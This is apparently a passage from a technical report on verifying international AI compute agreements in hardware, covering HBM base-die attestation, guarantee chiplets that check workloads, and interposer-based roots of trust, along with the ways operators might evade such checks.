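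The proposed defence relies on a second root of trust inside the processor's package. Early in start-up, the firmware obtains the TPM's public key and records it in the processor's root of trust. That root of trust then creates a signing key that depends on the record and a certificate that includes the record. The processor and the TPM exchange later messages through an encrypted session, and the firmware gives up its signing key if it detects a missing or altered message. A remote checker can see which TPM the processor was using and decide whether the two belong together.

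An accelerator could do the same with its memory. At start-up, the host's root of trust would record the public keys of all its HBM stacks and later sign that list together with the inspector's nonce. The simple relay would then fail, because the missing stack's key would not appear on the list from the accelerator at the declared site.

This still leaves two ways to cheat. An operator could move the whole accelerator and relay the challenge to it, and both host and memory would answer correctly from the wrong place. Or a company that can open packages could insert a device that forwards messages between the host and a distant stack, in place of the memory beside the host. The host would then record the distant stack's key as if that stack were in the same package. The Trusted Computing Group draft excludes attacks that open the package, so it offers no defence against the second method.

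Timing could help if the host times a fast hash instead of a slow signature. If signing takes a millisecond and the inserted device can get the answer faster than the host expects, the signal may have time to travel 100 kilometres through optical fibre and back. AuthenTree computes a hash in 96 clock cycles at a billion cycles a second, or about 0.1 microseconds, in which light in fibre can travel only about 10 metres and back. A base die could answer a quick hashed challenge first and sign the result afterwards. The host's hardware would have to measure the time, so inspectors would need to trust the host's designer. The link would also have to be faster than the IEEE 1500 port.

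Inspectors on site have a simpler method. A relay needs a connection, so they can disconnect the machine from every network, shield it if necessary, and then send the challenge with their own equipment. This works on a random sample of accelerators but would be too disruptive for frequent checks of every machine.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature most directly shows that the base die is genuine, provided that nobody has copied its key. CHIPS Alliance leaves attacks that open the package out of scope for Caliptra too, so the design does not promise to resist a state with a good laboratory.

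Copying keys one by one would still be expensive, because each base die has its own secret and a laboratory would have to repeat the attack for every false identity. 10,000 hidden accelerators with eight stacks each would need 80,000 stolen keys, and the laboratory would probably destroy many dies while extracting them. A flaw in the signing circuit or its firmware that let attackers read keys cheaply would be much more dangerous.

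The same signature does not show that the DRAM dies above belong to that base die. If the maker certifies the key at wafer test, it does so before the stack exists. A dishonest memory maker could then report a base die as scrap, put it into a hidden stack, and still have a working certificate for it.

A better arrangement would use two certificates. The foundry would certify the base die at wafer test, and the memory maker would certify the finished stack after its final test. The stack certificate could include identifiers or fingerprints of the DRAM dies. At start-up the base die could compare these with the dies it finds and include the result in its signed reply. To check fingerprints, it would need circuits for reading them, which a simple signing block lacks. This precaution is probably unnecessary against most opponents, because separating and rebonding the dies of a finished stack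 is far harder than moving the whole stack.

A stack can sign for itself, but a bare stack cannot reliably identify what it is connected to, so the inspector also needs the host's signature to show that the stack sits in a particular accelerator. In the Trusted Computing Group's scheme, the host reports the keys it finds and a remote checker compares the combination with the register, without either chip going through a pairing step at the factory. An agreement could use the same method and record which stacks each accelerator contains when it leaves the packaging plant. If an operator later replaced a stack, the reported keys would no longer match the record.

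That list shows only which keys responded through the test port or the management network, not which memory handles traffic on the data channels. In a tampered package, a genuine base die might respond to the inspector while other memory handled the data. JEDEC's 2015 text already requires test registers that compress the signals on a stack's data lines into a checksum. The host could write a random pattern through the data channels and request a signed checksum of it. This would tie the key to the memory that receives the data, provided the host can be trusted.

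### Memory that works only with a registered host

A stricter design would make the memory useless in an unregistered accelerator. SPDM allows both sides to authenticate each other, so the base die could challenge the host with a nonce at every start-up and open the data channels only after the host had signed it with a registered key.

This would directly address the trade in desoldered memory, because a stack from a scrapped accelerator would not work in a new, undeclared one, even if no inspector ever saw it. An attacker would have to break the lock in each stack or get a registered host's key. One likely method is glitching, which briefly disturbs the voltage or clock to make a circuit skip a check. Caliptra's threat analysis includes such attacks and calls for repeated checks and sensors. Older HBM and memory from makers outside the agreement would not have the lock.

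The lock could also stop legitimate machines. If each stack's lock failed to open once in 100,000 starts, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators with 800,000 stacks would lose about eight accelerators every time it restarted. A lost registration key or an expired certificate could stop many more at once. An attestation failure is less disruptive, because a stack that cannot sign can still store data while someone investigates.

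Coercion is the more serious political problem. Whoever controls the list of registered hosts could remotely disable another country's accelerators by withdrawing or refusing to renew their registrations. A rival government could order a company under its jurisdiction to do this to a state that depends on imported memory.

Designers could reduce the risk by making the pairing permanent. The packaging plant would burn the host's public key into the base die's fuses, and no later message could change it. Nobody could then use the lock to switch off a working accelerator. But the lock would not hinder a smuggler who moves the complete accelerator, because the memory would still be with its registered host. A plant that paired a stack with the wrong host would have to scrap the stack.

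Another option is to divide control of the registration key. If two rival states each hold half, both must agree to register a host, so either can block the other. Adding a neutral third holder and requiring any two of the three to sign could prevent a deadlock. Shared control works better for adding new hosts than for renewing old ones, because a dispute over additions would delay new machines without stopping those already in use.

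### Designer, foundry and key issuer

Anyone who relies on a base die's signature has to trust the companies that designed the die, manufactured it and issued its certificate. Samsung could do all three for its standard HBM4. For SK hynix's HBM4, TSMC would manufacture the die and SK hynix would probably issue the certificate.

The designer has the best opportunity to cheat. It could add a secret command that reveals the key, or weaken the random number generator so that its output looks random but has only 2^40 values, about a trillion. The designer could then compute every possible key in advance. In a register of 50 million stacks, about 1,100 pairs would share a key, which would expose the weakness, but a careful designer could avoid these repeats by mixing each die's serial number into its secret.

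A foundry could change the design before manufacturing it or produce extra dies, both of which Tashdid and colleagues list among the threats to chiplets. If the secret comes from equipment outside the die, whoever operates that equipment could keep a copy. Caliptra can use a secret from outside, one from the chip's own generator, or a combination of the two. If it combines them, someone would need both parts to work out the key. Under an AI agreement, inspectors could supply the outside part.

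The key issuer could certify hidden stacks, or computer programs that imitate them, without altering any chips. This would be harder if the issuer had to record every certificate in a shared public log and inspectors rejected any certificate not listed there. Inspectors could then compare the number of entries with the foundry's count of working dies. An issuer that wanted to hide 100,000 stacks would have to add 100,000 extra certificates to the log or ship the stacks without valid ones.

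Inspectors could also replace the factory's key with one that the factory does not know. Caliptra has two slots of one-time fuses that a new owner can fill with random data. The chip combines this data with its original secret to derive a new key. Someone who copied the original secret beforehand cannot compute the new key. CHIPS Alliance intended this feature for data centre owners, but inspectors could use it when they first register a stack.

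They would have to do so in person or over a connection they trust. The old key authenticates the new one, so a thief with the old key could register a false replacement. The slots also don't protect against a designer who has built in a way to read the new data.

### The fear of hidden functions

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or off switches. The regulator published no technical evidence, but the episode shows how a government may react to even the suggestion of a security feature that a rival controls.

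People might be more suspicious of a signing base die than of a separate security chip, because all data moving between the accelerator and HBM passes through the base die. A hidden circuit there could stop the memory when it detected a particular pattern in the data. The pattern might arrive in an ordinary file or request, so the circuit would not need a network connection. Stealing data would be harder, because the data would have to leave through the host.

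The layout can address part of this concern. A block that only signs needs connections to the test port, its fuses and the power supply, but none to the data channels. An examiner could check that no other wires lead to it. The memory lock can't offer the same assurance, because it must be able to block the data.

Open designs address another part of the problem. Tao, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Open Se Cura* that most roots of trust are proprietary and that users lack permission to inspect them. They built an open one in 16 nm silicon, so the idea works in practice. Caliptra publishes its code, tests and validation results. Microsoft commissioned an outside security review of an early version, which NCC Group describes in its *Public Report* (2023). A rival state would presumably want to choose its own reviewers, which an open design allows.

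However, a published design covers only the root of trust, not the rest of the base die, and it does not show that the foundry made what the files describe. AuthenTree has the same limitation. Tashdid and colleagues say it does not detect malicious functions inside a genuine chiplet, and they leave these to other tests.

If states distrust the key issuer, they could hold a joint key ceremony. Representatives of each state would meet in a guarded room, inspect the equipment, and generate the top-level signing key together. Each would leave with a share of the key, and no single share would be enough to sign. They would use the key to certify the lesser keys on the production lines, which would need their own supervision. The ceremony prevents one state from secretly issuing top-level certificates, but it cannot reveal a hidden circuit.

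To look for hidden circuits, inspectors have to take some dies apart. They would choose finished stacks at random, remove the chip layers one by one, photograph them with an electron microscope, and compare the pictures with the agreed layout. A single sample could be enough if every die contains the same hidden circuit, but if the foundry has altered only 1 percent of the dies, inspectors would have to take apart about 300 to be reasonably sure of finding an altered one.

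This method is slow, especially for a 4 nm base die, and the pictures could reveal the memory maker's trade secrets. Small changes to the chemical treatment of the silicon can also alter a transistor without changing the wires above it, so comparing the wiring would miss them. The smallest possible signing block, with no firmware and a regular layout, would be easier to examine. Examiners from both sides could view the pictures in a joint laboratory without taking copies home.

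Both sides of an agreement can use the same examination. The state that buys the memory wants to know that it contains no off switch, and the state that checks the register wants to know that nobody kept a way to copy the keys. If the memory came from CXMT, foreign inspectors would have to trust a Chinese designer and key issuer, and China would have to open its own base dies to the kind of inspection it might demand of SK hynix or Nvidia.

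## Checking AI workloads from beneath the memory stack

Inspectors can identify hardware by having its base die sign a nonce, but the signature doesn't show what the hardware has been doing. The base die gives the same reply whether its accelerator is running a chatbot or training a model that an agreement forbids. In *Guaranteeable Memory*, James Petrie proposes checking the workload itself from the same place in the package. An open-source "guarantee chiplet" beneath the HBM stacks would observe the memory traffic and sign statements about it. Petrie presented the idea as a poster on 19 July 2025 at the *Workshop on Technical AI Governance*, part of the major machine learning conference ICML.

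The chiplet would still need its own signing key and identity. Without them, an operator could take a statement from a compliant machine and present it as the record of a different one.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains most of the underlying methods. It describes a "guarantee processor", a small chip that checks an accelerator's work against agreed rules, and discusses HBM as one of several places the chip could go.

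### What passes through the base of a stack

When a language model generates text, most of the memory traffic is the host reading weights (the model's parameters). The host also reads the stored context, which holds intermediate results for all the earlier words so the host doesn't have to recompute them. Activations, the results that one layer of the network passes to the next, are often written to memory and read back. Training adds gradients, which the host uses to correct the weights.

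The host's programs, called kernels, come from the same memory. But they are small and the host keeps copies in its own cache, so a kernel may cross the base die once and then run for hours.

This traffic has no labels, so the chiplet would receive short pieces of data with addresses and would need the developer to declare what they are. Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers declare each operation either in advance or as it happens. Many current models select which part of the network to use for each word as they run, so their developers could not declare everything in advance. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the declarations would total about 10 kilobytes a second per accelerator. At that rate, 100,000 accelerators would produce a gigabyte every second, too much for each chiplet to keep a copy of the whole record.

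### Memory snapshots

The simplest check compares the memory at two moments. Petrie and Aarne take the method from a 2023 paper by Shavit on verifying training runs. With a chiplet under each stack, it could work like this:

1. At a random moment, the chiplet hashes the contents of its stack and signs the hash together with the time. It does the same again a few seconds later.
2. The operator saves full copies of the memory at both moments, along with the code and the input data.
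3. If inspectors choose this pair of snapshots, the operator sends the copies to a secure facility, which hashes them to confirm that they are genuine.
4. The facility reruns the declared work from the earlier snapshot and checks whether it arrives at the later one.

The memory has to stay unchanged while the chiplet hashes it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a speed of about 34 gigabits a second for one hashing circuit on a reprogrammable chip. One such circuit would take 8.5 seconds to hash a 36-gigabyte stack, and twelve would take 0.7 seconds. Pausing for 0.7 seconds once an hour would take up 0.02 percent of the machine's time. However, all the stacks in a job would have to pause at the same step for their snapshots to be consistent with one another.

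Storing memory snapshots looks affordable if inspectors quickly choose which ones to check. A thousand accelerators with eight stacks each hold 288 terabytes. At the drive size and price Cankaya and colleagues assume, keeping one snapshot a day for a week would take 72 hard drives and cost about €36,000, compared with about $30 million for the accelerators.

Taking the snapshots close together also limits how much work has to be rerun. Rerunning ten seconds of work from 10,000 accelerators would take 100 accelerators about 17 minutes, assuming they could process it piece by piece without losing speed.

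### What the verifier must be able to recompute

Cankaya and colleagues list what a rerun needs besides the code and data: the batch composition (which requests the host processed together), the kernel versions, how the operator divided the work among chips, and the random seeds. All of these can change the result slightly, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions affects the last digits.

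Small differences matter most if the verifier has only a hash, because one wrong bit changes the whole hash. They matter less with a full snapshot, because the facility can compare the numbers and accept tiny errors. But this tolerance also lets a cheat hide some information in the last digits.

This problem has become easier. Cankaya and colleagues report that inference on the same hardware, with the same kernels and batch size, already produces bit-for-bit identical results in many fast systems. In June 2026 MIRI, the institute behind the draft agreement on AI chips, published a report showing that software can simulate a GPU's rounding and reproduce its results exactly. A verifier might therefore not need the same accelerator model, though simulation could be much slower.

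The rerun also requires computing infrastructure that all parties trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this "a tall order", because each party has to be confident that the facility will not leak what it processes.

### Checking computations on the spot

Petrie's proposal also includes random checks by the chiplet itself, which would avoid sending the data anywhere. Most AI work consists of multiplying matrices, large tables of numbers. If the host declares that it has multiplied *A* by *B* and obtained *C*, the chiplet could randomly pick one entry of *C* and recompute it from one row of *A* and one column of *B*. For matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, this takes 8,192 multiplications, while the full product takes about 550 billion. But a cheat who changes only a few entries will probably escape detection.

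A method that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 covers the whole product. The checker picks a random list of zeros and ones, *r*, and compares

*A* × (*B* × *r*) with *C* × *r*.

If *C* is wrong, the two sides differ at least half the time, so ten rounds would miss an error less than once in a thousand. Each round takes about 200 million multiplications. Rounding makes the two sides agree only approximately, so very small changes to *C* could still pass.

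Petrie and Aarne's target is a guarantee processor that can double-check one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. Blackwell uses up to 1,200 watts, so at the same efficiency the checker would use about 6 watts. That is a lot of heat for a base die, but eight chiplets could share the work at less than a watt each.

### Hashing everything or sampling

An HBM4 stack with 2,048 connections, each running at 8 gigabits a second, carries about 2 terabytes every second. Hashing all of it would take about 480 of the circuits that Cankaya and colleagues describe. These would fill about five mid-range reprogrammable chips for each stack, or forty for an accelerator with eight stacks. Dedicated circuits would be much smaller, but they would still produce heat beneath the memory stack, where heat is a problem.

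Yogananda and Li (2026), in *Beyond Host-Side Control*, model the temperature of a stack with sixteen DRAM dies. In their model, each extra watt in the base die warms the hottest DRAM die by about 2.3 °C. Their typical loaded stack is already at 85 °C and the limit is 95 °C, which leaves room for about 4.3 more watts. A circuit that hashed the full traffic could therefore use at most 0.26 trillionths of a joule per bit, less than the 0.45 that the base die's half of the ordinary link to the host already uses.

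Sampling avoids this. If the chiplet hashed one part in a thousand of the traffic, a single circuit could keep up and would be idle half the time. The chiplet could copy a megabyte into a buffer in half a microsecond, then take a quarter of a millisecond to hash it. Under Yogananda and Li's assumptions, the buffer would add about 0.4 watts and warm the stack by 1 °C.

Full hashing would not help much anyway, because a hash is useful only if someone can later produce the data that was hashed. Storing 2 terabytes a second is not feasible, and rerunning every workload to regenerate the data would take a second data centre.

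The formula for sampling chips from a register also applies here, so the chance of catching a cheat depends on the number of checks, not on the amount of traffic. The table assumes that each check reliably detects false work, and that a cluster of 1,000 accelerators with eight stacks each runs one check per stack per hour.

| Share of work that is false | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Time needed |
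|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 27 seconds |
| 1% | 299 | 2 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 22 minutes |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3.7 hours |

These times are encouraging, even if each check detects false work only half the time and inspectors need twice as many checks. Hidden work that leaves little for the chiplet to sample is a harder problem.

### Work that hardly touches the memory

Petrie claims that the design's main advantage is direct access to memory. This is a real advantage, since large models do not fit anywhere else on the accelerator. But the host also has its own memory, such as the 50-megabyte cache on an Nvidia H100, and programmers try to keep data there because it is faster. A well-written kernel may perform several steps before writing to HBM, so the chiplet would have to recompute all of them to check the result. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that hidden state inside the accelerator would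 make such checks difficult.

A cheat could exploit this. While a model generates text, the host's arithmetic units are often idle, waiting for memory. A hidden job that kept its data in the cache could use the spare capacity. If it took 5 percent of the computing but caused only 0.1 percent of the traffic, inspectors would need about 3,000 traffic samples instead of 59 to find it. The host may also be able to use memory that the chiplet does not monitor, attached to an ordinary processor nearby.

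Serious work would be hard to do this way. An H100's 50 megabytes of cache is far too little for a large model, and although 10,000 H100s have 500 gigabytes in total, they would have to exchange results constantly over a network that usually delivers data into HBM. Still, because of the loophole, the chiplet would only partly achieve Petrie's aim of giving guarantees without relying on the accelerator die. Without trusting the host, it could show that the declared work was correct, but not nearly as well that the host did nothing else.

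Petrie and Aarne note that modified kernels could also hide data by encrypting it before writing it to HBM and decrypting it after reading. They estimate that doing this for all of an H100's memory traffic would use about 11 percent of the GPU's power, which a determined cheat might accept. However, the encrypted numbers would not match the declared operations, so the workload would fail the random checks. Encryption is mainly a problem for a chiplet that only monitors for suspicious patterns. An agreement would have to require readable memory, and some customers would object because they want encryption to protect their own data.

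### One stack and one accelerator at a time

Accelerators normally spread each large matrix over all their stacks to use the full bandwidth, so a single chiplet would have only about an eighth of the numbers it needed. With Freivalds's method, each chiplet can multiply its own share by *r*, and the chiplets can then add up their partial results by exchanging lists of 8,192 numbers instead of matrices with 67 million. The chiplets would also need the host's scheme for distributing addresses among the stacks, which the host's designer may regard as a trade secret.

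Large training runs pose the same problem on a bigger scale. Petrie and Aarne point out that each accelerator, viewed alone, may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplications. If an agreement limits the total computing used for a model, a developer could present one large run as several small ones. Inspectors would have to trace data between machines, perhaps by comparing hashes of what one accelerator sent and another received. Petrie and Aarne prefer to put a checker on the network connection because it could observe those transfers directly.

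Even a complete record of multiplications would not show what a model was for. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a companion to Petrie and Aarne's paper, recommends starting with a simple claim about how many operations a training run used.

### Delay

A chiplet that only monitored the traffic would add little delay. One that received and forwarded every transfer would add more, and the settings of a standard host, which reads data from memory after a fixed number of clock ticks, would have to allow for it. Yogananda and Li's simulations suggest the delay would be tolerable. In their model, a link between dies that took 10 nanoseconds each way added 20 to 23 nanoseconds to a memory access without reducing bandwidth. At 40 nanoseconds each way, continuous reading slowed by 7 to 16 percent.

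### Keeping the weights secret

Unlike a signing block, a guarantee chiplet can't be kept separate from the data channels, because its job is to read the data. That data can include a developer's model weights, which may be the developer's most valuable secret.

The hashes reveal little about large blocks of weights, but short pieces of text are more exposed. Cankaya and colleagues show that an inspector who receives the hash of a single word or word fragment can hash all 200,000 possibilities and find the match. The chiplet could prevent this by hashing larger blocks and mixing in a random number that it gives only to the operator.

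A malicious chiplet could also hide stolen data in its signed statements, though only a little if the agreement kept those statements short and rare. If each of 8,000 stacks sent one statement a minute with 32 bytes hidden in it, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than seven years. A short secret, such as a password, would still fit in a single statement.

Cankaya and colleagues doubt that rivals can come to trust any single chip this much. They propose instead hashing the traffic on the cables in and out of the data centre, with optical splitters that let each side check the other's equipment. Their design needs no jointly trusted processor and no change to the accelerator, but it cannot observe memory or directly detect hidden work that stays inside the building.

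### Does a common standard still help?

Petrie argues that a chiplet built around the HBM standard would work with several leading accelerators. The argument is a good one where memory follows the standard, because every host then uses the same commands to open, read and write rows. But it is weaker now than in 2025, because custom HBM can replace the standard interface with a private link. Designers have good reasons to switch. In Yogananda and Li's model, for example, a narrow link frees 61 percent of the host's edge that the memory interface would otherwise occupy.

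A separate chiplet between the host and the base die would have to support every private link, and each designer would have to disclose how its link works. Private links would have less effect on a checking block inside the base die. If the memory controller also moves there, the block could read requests after the controller had decoded them. The approach would then depend on persuading a few companies, such as Nvidia for NVHBM, rather than on a common standard.

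### Protection by position

The third advantage Petrie claims is that a chiplet under the stack is physically hard to reach. To bypass it, someone would have to lift the memory and reconnect thousands of tiny contacts. Baker and colleagues similarly describe tapping the link between a chip and its HBM as very difficult, partly because the two share a package. This close integration also makes the chiplet hard to add.

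If the chiplet were a separate die beneath the memory stack, a company that can already desolder HBM for reuse might remove it and attach the stack without it. Building the checker into the base die would be safer, because the company would then need different memory to avoid the checks. In either case, inspectors would notice the missing signatures as long as they kept asking for them and nobody had copied the keys.

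### How far the idea has got

Nobody appears to have built a guarantee chiplet, and in June 2026 Cankaya and colleagues still listed it among proposed solutions. The closest hardware that Petrie and Aarne mention is a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use from outside. Power readings can help identify the type of work but cannot confirm a particular computation.

Petrie and Aarne wanted their guarantees ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now seems out of reach for anything inside an HBM stack. They roughly estimated that manufacturers would need one to four years to add new hardware to the leading accelerators. Older machines would then remain useful for the most advanced AI work for about another three or four years.

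A cheaper trial could start with existing parts. Petrie and Aarne point out that network cards can already read HBM through the host, so a modified card could take snapshots without a new base die. A skilled cheat might make the host return false data, so this would be a weak safeguard against a state. But it would let researchers test the parts of the scheme that do not depend on the checker's location, such as whether an outsider can rerun a few seconds of a large training job and get the same numbers.

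## Interposers: can the package itself carry an identity?

An identity in the base die moves with its memory stack. The interposer stays behind when someone removes a stack, so an identity there would belong to the whole package. It could help show that a particular host and set of stacks left the factory together. But most interposers in today's AI accelerators have no transistors, so they cannot hold a secret key or sign anything.

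Security texts also use "interposer" for an unrelated tampering device, like the one in the Trusted Computing Group's draft.

### Wiring, transistors and bridges

A passive interposer contains wiring and perhaps simple components such as capacitors. An active interposer also has transistors. *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems* (2021) lists network routers, voltage regulators and sensors as examples of what an active interposer can contain. A silicon bridge is a much smaller piece of silicon under the edges of neighbouring chips that provides very fine wiring only where they meet. Bridges can also be passive or active.

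TSMC's CoWoS is the leading packaging platform for AI chips, according to TrendForce's *AI Boom Drives Demand for Ultra-Large Packaging* (2025). TSMC's *CoWoS®* describes three versions. CoWoS-S has a large silicon interposer with built-in capacitors, CoWoS-R uses layers of polymer and copper instead of silicon, and CoWoS-L has a moulded interposer with embedded silicon bridges. All three are passive in their standard form.

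Microsoft's Maia 200 has a CoWoS-S interposer under one processor die and six HBM3E stacks, a layout that SemiAnalysis compares to Nvidia's H100. Nvidia plans to use CoWoS-L for Rubin Ultra in 2027, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026). Intel's alternative, EMIB, uses bridges in the package substrate instead of a full interposer. In *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*, Ahmad, DC and colleagues (2026) expect Google to use the newest version of EMIB in a future accelerator. That version has ten metal layers and capacitors, but no transistors.

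This may change soon. In 2026 TSMC presented an active bridge, which has transistors that restore weakened signals. The test package has twelve HBM4 stacks, and each pair of stacks shares a bridge. SemiAnalysis thinks the package matches the design of AMD's MI450 accelerator. Intel also has active bridges on its roadmap, though Ahmad and colleagues consider TSMC further along.

The large dies beneath the processors in AMD's MI300, which is already on sale, are a borderline case. FundaAI, a commentary blog, describes them as segments of an active interposer. They contain transistors, but they handle input and output for the processors, so an identity circuit there would in practice belong to the host.

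### What a passive interposer can carry

The simplest way to give an interposer an identity is to mark it with an individual number or lot code. This takes an extra step, such as laser engraving, because the factory prints the same wiring pattern on every copy. After assembly, the chips cover the top of the interposer and the substrate covers the bottom, so an inspector would probably need X-rays to find the mark. Any company able to make the interposer could also copy the mark.

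A maker could also create a number that the host can read. The maker would add a row of spare wires and cut some of them with a laser, and the host would test which ones still conduct. This would need spare contacts on the host, and the number would still be easy to copy.

Electrical properties are harder to copy because wires vary slightly in resistance and delay. Some physically unclonable functions (PUFs) send two signals from one chip to another and record which arrives first. The transistors that send and compare the signals are in the chips, so the interposer between them can be passive. Because the result depends on both chips as well as the wires, it is a poor fingerprint of the interposer alone but could be a good one of the whole assembly. Nobody seems to have tested this on the links between a host and its HBM.

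The moulded interposer in CoWoS-L can contain small embedded chips, and TSMC already puts separate capacitor chips there. A tiny signing chip could perhaps be embedded in the same way, giving the package its own key while the rest of the interposer stayed passive. This would require a new package design but no new type of packaging.

### An interposer that polices traffic

Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues (2019), in *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust*, propose an active interposer as the trusted backbone of a package whose other chips may all be malicious. The interposer has to come from a trusted factory. They assume that a company buys processor and memory chiplets on the open market, and that any processor chiplet might read data meant for another, impersonate it, or alter and divert its messages. Their threat model excludes malicious circuits inside the memory itself and secrets that leak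 through timing or power use.

Every message between chiplets passes through circuits in the interposer. The interface under each processor attaches a fixed ID to its requests, so one processor cannot pose as another. A monitor in front of each memory chiplet compares the request with a list of rules and blocks anything that no rule allows. In one test, a rule limited a processor to a 32-kilobyte block of memory. When the processor requested an address outside the block, the monitor dropped the request and returned an error. Another type of rule stops a processor from writing particular data, such as a secret key, into shared memory. But the monitor checks only for an exact value, so a malicious chiplet could presumably evade the rule by scrambling the key first.

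Nabeel and colleagues designed a 64-core system down to its physical layout and tested it in simulation, but did not manufacture it. It has four processor chiplets with small Arm cores and four memory chiplets. The interposer blocked all the attacks they tried. On a 65 nm process, the security circuits raised power use by 14.1 percent and the longest signal delay, which limits the clock speed, by 20.2 percent. They also increased the area of the interposer's circuits from 0.37 to 0.85 square millimetres, which added only about 2.5 percent to the circuit area of the whole system. The interposer itself did not have to grow, because its size depends on the chips above it.

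A longer version of the work, *2.5D Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2020), reports overheads of 1.13 percent in delay, 12.95 percent in power and 9.18 percent in circuit area. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the shorter version, because the longer one puts both the secure and the ordinary interposer on a 90 nm process. Each monitor had 16 rules of each type, and doubling that number roughly doubled most of the overheads. The design now also checks the messages that keep processors' local copies of data consistent. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) puts the average performance loss from these checks at about 4 percent.

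An AI accelerator would be much harder to monitor. Each monitor in the 2019 design handles at most one 32-bit word every 12.6 nanoseconds, or about 0.3 gigabytes a second, and an HBM4 stack carries over 6,000 times as much. A monitor that checked only addresses would process less data, but it would still have to keep up with the stack's commands.

Each fixed ID identifies a position on the interposer rather than a particular chip, so a replacement chip in the same position would get the same ID. To identify individual chips, the interposer would have to check a key or fingerprint in each one. The design already includes a trusted processor core that could do this, but Nabeel and colleagues did not implement the check.

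The threat model also suits an AI agreement poorly, because the 2020 version excludes physical attacks by the system's users, while inspectors have to worry most about the operator. Williams and colleagues argue that active interposers can use old processes such as 65 or 90 nm, so buyers could realistically have them made in a trusted domestic factory, but rival states would not agree on which factory to trust. An old process would still help both sides, because its larger features are easier to photograph and compare with an agreed layout than those of a 4 nm base die.

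### InterPUF

In *InterPUF*, Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman (2026) try to avoid relying on one trusted part. Their threat model includes counterfeit chiplets, tampering by the interposer's foundry, and dishonest assemblers and users. They still assume that the first registration is done in a trusted setting and that the parties to each check follow the protocol, though they may try to learn one another's secrets. Malicious circuits inside genuine chiplets are out of scope.

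The fingerprint comes from a reconfigurable interposer, in which a grid of switches can send signals along different routes. Two signals travel along routes of nominally equal length, and a circuit at the end records which arrives first as one bit. A grid of 16 by 16 switches with 40 to 80 pairs of routes, each in eight arrangements, gives 320 to 640 candidate bits. Tashdid and colleagues expect 60 to 80 percent of them to be steady enough to use. If only 60 percent are, the interposer would need at least 54 pairs to get 256 usable bits.

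The checks then work as follows:

1. At registration, the interposer hashes its steady bits into a digest, *R*. The raw race results never leave the interposer.
2. Each chiplet hashes its own ID and a secret together with *R*, and gives the interposer only the resulting hash, *G*.
3. At a later check, the interposer prepares an encrypted version of a circuit that recalculates *G*. The chiplet runs it without learning the interposer's inputs, and the interposer does not learn the chiplet's.
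4. The interposer learns whether the new hash equals *G*, and receives a token that is valid only for that session.

This kind of joint calculation on secret inputs is called multi-party computation. A chiplet passes only if it has the right secret and is on the right interposer.

Tashdid and colleagues wrote the circuits in a hardware design language and estimated their size for a 14 nm process. They simulated the races separately on five virtual chips.

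| Measure | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Area on the interposer | 790 to 868 square micrometres, or 0.05 to 0.23 percent of the example designs |
| Area on each chiplet | About 7,000 square micrometres, or 0.48 to 2.02 percent |
| Power | About 0.01 milliwatts on the interposer and 0.24 on each chiplet |
| Time | 2 nanoseconds for a race, under 32 for a hash, and 5 to 30 microseconds for the joint calculation |
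| Agreement between readings of one chip | 98.2 percent of bits |
| Difference between chips | 46.5 percent of bits |
| Accuracy of an attempt to predict responses | 46.8 percent, no better than guessing |

*InterPUF* gives an authentication time of tens of nanoseconds in its abstract, but the joint calculation takes microseconds, a difference that would hardly matter to an inspector. Each check transfers 0.6 to 1 megabyte, which even HBM's slow IEEE 1500 port could carry in less than 0.2 seconds. The circuit would take up more area on the older processes usually used for active interposers, though probably still very little.

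Reliability is a bigger concern. If 98.2 percent of bits are right on average, all 256 will be right, and the hash will match, in fewer than one in a hundred readings. The design repeats each race, takes a majority vote and discards unsteady bits, but it makes stored correction data optional, and a real product would probably need it. The prediction test is also weak evidence of security, because it used a simple statistical method and only 8,000 recorded responses.

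A more basic problem is that a dishonest interposer could replace the encrypted circuit it prepares with one that reveals the chiplet's secret. Stronger versions of the method can prevent this but add overhead. An outside inspector also couldn't check the session token without information that the interposer does not share, so the interposer would have to sign the result with a key that the inspector trusts.

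InterPUF can also check for changes to the wiring. It speeds up the losing route in a race, one switch at a time, until that route wins. If this takes an unusual number of switches, someone may have added a circuit to the wiring. The test might expose a device that replaces a stack and relays its messages to the real stack elsewhere. But InterPUF depends on reconfigurable interposers, which Tashdid and colleagues describe as a research topic. Most commercial interposers have fixed wiring.

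### Binding the parts together

Binding means tying one host, its memory stacks and one interposer into a single package identity. A packaging plant could calculate it as

*P* = hash(*K*₀, *K*₁, …, *K*₈, *I*),

where *K*₀ is the host's public key, *K*₁ to *K*₈ are the keys of eight stacks in order of position, and *I* is the interposer's number or fingerprint. If any part changes, so does *P*.

The plant could sign *P* and register it with the list of parts, so that inspectors can compare the record with the keys that respond. A joint signature goes further by having the host and all eight stacks sign both *P* and the inspector's random number at every check. Known methods can combine the nine signatures into one that is valid only if every key took part. A passive interposer cannot sign, so the inspector would have to rely on the host's reading of *I*.

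Neither method proves that the parts are in the same package, because an operator could relay the messages to a distant stack. A fingerprint that depends on the wires and the chips at both ends would make relaying harder, provided the host's measurement could be trusted.

### A moved stack, a repair and an undeclared plant

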